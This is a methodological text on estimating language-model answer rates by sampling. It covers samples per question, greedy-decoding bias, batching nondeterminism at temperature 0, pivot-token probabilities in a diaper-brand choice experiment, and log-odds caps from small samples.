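Some studies sample one answer per question, as bin Ahmad and Takemoto apparently did with their self-driving car scenarios. This gives an unbiased estimate of the overall rate of A answers, because the model answers A to each question q with probability p(q). If that probability is 60% for each of 100 questions, the researcher will find about 60 As and 40 Bs.

However, the individual answers are misleading. A model that always answers A to 60 of the questions and always answers B to the other 40 would produce the same totals. A researcher who treats each answer as a fixed preference would report 60 preferences for A and 40 for B, when the model leans slightly towards A on every question.

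A second sample per question is enough to tell these two models apart. When the probability of A is p, both samples are A with probability p². The model at 60% would give two As on about 36 questions, and the model with fixed answers on 60. The share of questions with two As estimates the average of p². Subtracting the square of the overall rate gives the variance of p between questions, which is 0.36 − 0.36 = 0 for the model at 60% and 0.60 − 0.36 = 0.24 for the model with fixed answers.

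Single samples can also make a model appear to have position bias when it has none. If a model picks the kayak over the horse 60% of the time in either order, one sample in each order will give the same letter twice 48% of the time.

The standard error for one question is √(p(1 − p)/k), where k is the number of samples. The standard error of the average over N questions with the same p is smaller by a factor of √N. The table shows both for p = 0.6 and 100 questions, in percentage points.

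| Samples per question | Standard error for one question | Standard error for the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 15 | 1.5 |

One sample per question gives a usable overall rate but almost no information about any particular question. Even with ten samples per question, a 60% preference is hard to distinguish from an even split.

### Too few samples or too few questions

Those standard errors cover only the 100 questions on the list. Researchers usually want to draw conclusions about a wider class of questions, such as moral dilemmas in general, and another list of 100 dilemmas would have given a different average. Sampling more answers to the same questions can't reduce the error that comes from the choice of questions.

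Let V be the variance of p between questions and W the average of p(1 − p). If the researcher picks N questions at random and draws k samples for each, then

(standard error)² = V/N + W/(N × k)

The V term is the error from too few questions, and the W term is the error from too few samples. Suppose the model answers A 90% of the time on half of all possible questions and 30% on the rest. The true rate is 60%, V is 0.09 and W is 0.15. The table compares three ways to spend 1,000 replies, with errors in percentage points.

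| Design | Error from the choice of questions | Error from sampling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 questions, 100 samples each | 9.5 | 1.2 | 9.6 |
| 100 questions, 10 samples each | 3.0 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 questions, 1 sample each | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The best way to estimate an overall rate is to ask as many different questions as possible and sample each one once. The questions have to differ in substance, because a thousand rewordings of ten dilemmas are closer to the top row of the table than to the bottom one. A researcher who wants to know how strongly the model leans toward one answer on each question needs many samples per question. If the claim is only about a fixed list, such as the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, the V term drops out.

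Greedy decoding removes nearly all of the sampling error but none of the error from the choice of questions. It also adds a bias that more questions can't remove. In this example, the greedy rate approaches 50% rather than 60%, because A is the more likely answer on half of the questions.

### Changing the settings in a study of patient rankings

*Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) provides a direct comparison on real models. Wu and Xiao asked models which of two simulated patients should be treated first. Some fields in the patients' records predicted medical risk, while others tracked a hidden group label that stood in for an attribute such as race. The researchers controlled whether these group-linked fields predicted anything. To measure a model's reliance on them, they replaced one patient's values with those the patient would have had in the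 other group, then calculated the change in how often the model picked that patient.

For most models, the study used one answer per prompt at temperature 0. As a check, it also ran each prompt 20 times on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at temperature 1. The table shows DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's reliance in percentage points. The reference is the reliance of a simple statistical model fitted to the same 80 example patients that the language model saw.

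| Group-linked fields | One answer, temperature 0 | Twenty samples, temperature 1 | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict nothing | 22.7 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Predict risk | 22.2 | 16.3 | 23.2 |

When the fields predicted nothing, both methods showed that the model relied on them too much. When the fields did predict risk, the two methods led to different conclusions. The single answers suggested that the model relied on the fields about as much as it should, while the samples suggested that its reliance was 7 points too low. The two methods differed by about 6 points in both conditions, and the 95% confidence intervals for the difference excluded zero.

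Wu and Xiao point out that the check changed both the temperature and the number of answers, but most of the 6-point gap must come from the temperature. The results average over 99 pairs of patients with four prompts each, so 20 samples per prompt leave a sampling error of at most about 1.1 points, and temperature-0 answers have almost none.

Greedy decoding can exaggerate an effect like this or hide it. If changing the group-linked fields raises the probability of picking a patient from 40% to 60%, the rate in the greedy answers jumps from 0% to 100%. If it raises the probability from 60% to 90%, the greedy rate stays at 100%. The overall bias depends on how many of the probabilities cross one half.

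The single answers also hid how the effect varied between pairs. A pair's effect can only be −100, −50, 0, 50 or 100 points when each of its four prompts is answered once. With 20 samples per prompt, at least 93 of the 99 pairs in each condition had effects between those values. The single-answer and 20-sample effects were only moderately correlated, at 0.47 when the fields predicted nothing and 0.65 when they predicted risk.

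### Three hundred identical answers

Sampling many times doesn't help much if the temperature is close to zero. In a pilot test for *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B to name one destination for a traveler leaving Indianapolis. At temperature 0.2, all 300 replies named Chicago O'Hare. At temperature 1, 97% named O'Hare and 3% named Midway, Chicago's other airport.

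Three hundred identical answers sampled at temperature 0.2 give little more information than one greedy reply about whether a choice is near-certain, because that temperature multiplies the log-odds by five. If the choice depends on a single token, a 97–3 split at temperature 1 becomes about 35 million to 1, and even a 60–40 split becomes 88–12.

If an airport had a 1% chance of being named at temperature 1, it would be missing from all 300 replies only about 5% of the time, so any airport that didn't appear probably has less than a 1% chance. Under greedy decoding, an answer that never appears could have a probability of up to one half.

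When asked to name one airport, the model nearly always chooses O'Hare, and the samples at temperature 1 reflected this accurately. Huang and colleagues concluded that single choices fail to capture the model's distribution, and had it write out a probability for each destination instead. Its lists included about 35 airports. But writing a list of probabilities is a different task from choosing an airport, and the list may not match the model's choices.

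### Why temperature 0 may not repeat exactly

Greedy decoding involves no random draws, so the same prompt should always produce the same reply. The reply sometimes differs anyway, because the logits can change slightly between runs.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect a sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 leaves it at 100. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

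A language model computes its logits from very long sums. Hydari and Iqbal cite researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, who explain that servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and that the software may add the numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch. The same batch normally gives the same result, but users don't control which other requests share a batch with theirs. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), companies are also likely to send successive requests to different processors, which adds further variation.

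*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) measures how often batching changes the top token. It compares results at 32,640 positions from a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, run on the same text alone and in a batch of 32.

| Number format | Positions where the top token changed |
|---|---|
| 32-bit (float32) | 0 |
| 16-bit (float16) | 45 |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 320 |

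Bfloat16 is common and keeps fewer significant digits than float16. When the researchers ran the model alone a second time, nothing changed in any format.

The top token changed only where the two leading tokens were nearly tied. In another float16 run, it changed at 62 positions (0.19%), and at all of them the top two logits differed by less than 0.05, a split of about 51–49 or closer. Shifts are larger in bfloat16, where about one position in a thousand had a shift of at least 0.375, enough to reverse a 59–41 split.

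A test like this can also miss the problem. In bfloat16, about 54% of the gaps between the top two logits changed when the text was 384 tokens long and the batch size was 8 or 16. None changed at 384 tokens with a batch size of 32, or at 512 tokens with any of the three batch sizes. A researcher who tested only the combinations without changes would wrongly conclude that the model always gives the same output for the same input.

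Batching is much more likely to change long replies than one-letter answers, because a change at any position can alter all the text after it. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty had small models solve school math problems, 53.8% of the greedy replies differed between running the model alone and running it in a batch of 32. A training method that widened the gap between the top two tokens reduced this to 38.1%, but also lowered accuracy somewhat. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example from a larger model, Qwen3-8B, which was run on one prompt alone and in four kinds of batch. In a batch of eight, the greedy reply diverged from the original at token 58, while the other three batches reproduced it. A different reply can still contain the same choice, but a model that reasons before it answers has more opportunities to reach a different one.

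Hardware also affects greedy replies. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. The accuracy and length of greedy replies varied between them, and using 32-bit arithmetic nearly eliminated the variation.

Models hosted by companies also vary between runs at temperature 0. Sun and Zhang found this in GPT-4o's probabilities at the pivot token. Wu and Xiao sent identical prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.5 at temperature 0 on different days in October 2026, and the answers matched on 390 of 396 prompts in one experiment and 1,191 of 1,200 in another. But only 317 of 394 answers matched between August and October. They attribute most of that difference to a change between the two dates that they couldn't identify. Repeating a greedy study of a hosted model a few months later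 may therefore change far more answers than repeating it the same week.

Token probabilities aren't exactly repeatable either. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) tested four models while varying which other prompts shared the batch. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. The softmax formula predicts a pattern like this, because a small shift d in the log-odds changes a probability p by about p(1 − p) × d. A shift of 0.05 moves a probability of 50% by about 1.25 percentage points and one of 99% by about 0.05 points. These errors are small compared with the sampling error from a few replies.

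Variation between greedy replies doesn't measure answer frequency. Suppose a model answers with one of two letters. If the more likely letter has a probability of 51%, ten trials at temperature 0 might produce both letters, but at 65% they would almost certainly produce the same letter every time. The mix at 51% would depend on other users' requests to the server.

### The diaper-brand experiment

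Sampling takes a lot of compute, and recording the probabilities at the pivot token gives more information from each reply. Sun and Zhang measured how much compute this saves in practice.

GPT-4o was told it was in a store buying diapers and could choose Pampers, Huggies or neither. Huggies always cost 30 cents each, and the price of Pampers ranged from 25 to 40 cents in one-cent steps. The model was sampled 1,000 times at each of the 16 prices, all at temperature 1, and never chose "neither" in the 16,000 replies.

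Ten patterns accounted for about 95% of the replies. The table shows eight of them, as shares of all replies. In each, the brand name followed in bold.

| Opening | Pampers | Huggies |
|---|---|---|
| "I would choose" | 37.1% | 26.5% |
| "I would choose to buy" | 22.9% | 3.0% |
| "Based on the information provided, I would choose" | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| "I would buy" | 0.9% | 0.6% |

The model chose Pampers in 89% of the replies that opened with "I would choose to buy", compared with 58% of those that opened with "I would choose". This doesn't show that the opening influenced the choice, because the table combines all 16 prices and the model may have worded its replies differently at different prices.

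The variances are more informative because Sun and Zhang calculated them separately at each price and then averaged them. The variance was 0.1109 for the choices and 0.0046 for the pivot-token probabilities. So about 4% of the variance in choices came from differences between runs before the brand name, and the rest came from the random draw of the brand name. Recording the probabilities removes the variance from that draw. A researcher who counts choices would need about 24 times as many replies to estimate the share choosing Pampers as precisely as one who records the probabilities.

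Sun and Zhang also estimated how sensitive the model's choices were to price, using 13 of the 16 prices. They determined how many replies per price a researcher would need for a 95% chance of getting an estimate close to the one from the full data.

| Target accuracy | Using probabilities | Using choices |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10% | 5 replies | 93 replies |
| Within 5% | 16 replies | 383 replies |

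These savings of 19 and 24 times apply to GPT-4o and this prompt. With GPT-5.2, a newer model, the saving was about 6 times.

Very small samples exaggerated price sensitivity when it was estimated from choices. With one reply per price, the average estimate was −8.754 from choices and −0.468 from probabilities, compared with −0.463 from the full data. The likely reason is that 13 single choices often show Pampers at every low price and Huggies at every high one. A standard choice model then fits an extremely steep curve, as if the language model switched brands with certainty at one price. A study using greedy decoding could produce the same impression with any number of replies.

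Asking GPT-4o for its probabilities didn't work as a substitute for observing its choices. Its stated chance of buying Pampers stayed between 42% and 49% whatever the price, but when it chose, it almost always bought them below 30 cents and bought them less often at higher prices. This is a reason for caution about the written probabilities in the airport study, which had no comparable check against the model's choices across different conditions.

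### What four samples can't measure

Small samples also limit how strong a preference can appear. If all of a model's replies choose A, the observed frequency is 100% and the log-odds are infinite. Researchers often avoid this by adding half a reply to each side. With k samples, of which n choose A, the smoothed log-odds are

log((n + ½) / (k − n + ½))

The highest possible value is log(2k + 1), which occurs when n equals k. For four samples this is log 9, or 2.20, which corresponds to a probability of 90%. The estimate can't exceed this even if the model would choose A every time.

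Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, used this formula with four samples per prompt. They had GPT-6 Luna play students with various preferences and choose between answers from two tutors. Each comparison used both orders of the answers and both ways of assigning the letters, for a total of four prompts and 16 samples.

All four samples agreed on 73% to 79% of prompts, depending on the group of simulated students, so most measurements were at the cap. Averaging the log-odds from the four prompts didn't help, because an average of capped values can't exceed the cap. In 38% to 41% of comparisons, all 16 samples favored the same answer, but the estimated probability was still 90%. Applying the formula once to all 16 samples would have raised the cap to log-odds of log 33, or a probability of about 97%.

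The next table shows how the cap affects preferences of different strengths. The last column is the average result from four samples, calculated from the formula.

| True probability of A | True log-odds | Average measured log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.69 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.14 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 2.19 |

With four samples, estimates of weak preferences are about right on average, but strong preferences become nearly indistinguishable. Going from 90% to 99% should add 2.40 to the log-odds, but the four-sample estimate rises by only 0.46. A study could therefore find that a model's strong preferences are all about equally strong only because it drew too few samples.

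Repeatability checks don't reveal this problem. Puech and colleagues compared two halves of each prompt's samples and estimated a reliability of 0.99. But both halves have a cap, so they agree closely whether the true probability is 95% or 99.99%.

The cap did little harm to their simulation of students' choices. Two of the researchers judged a sample of the comparisons, and where the model's estimated probability was 90%, they chose the option it favored 85% of the time. The cap matters more when researchers use log-odds to measure the strength of the model's own preferences. To record a preference as strong as 99% with this formula, they would need at least 49 samples per prompt, with the model choosing the same option every time.
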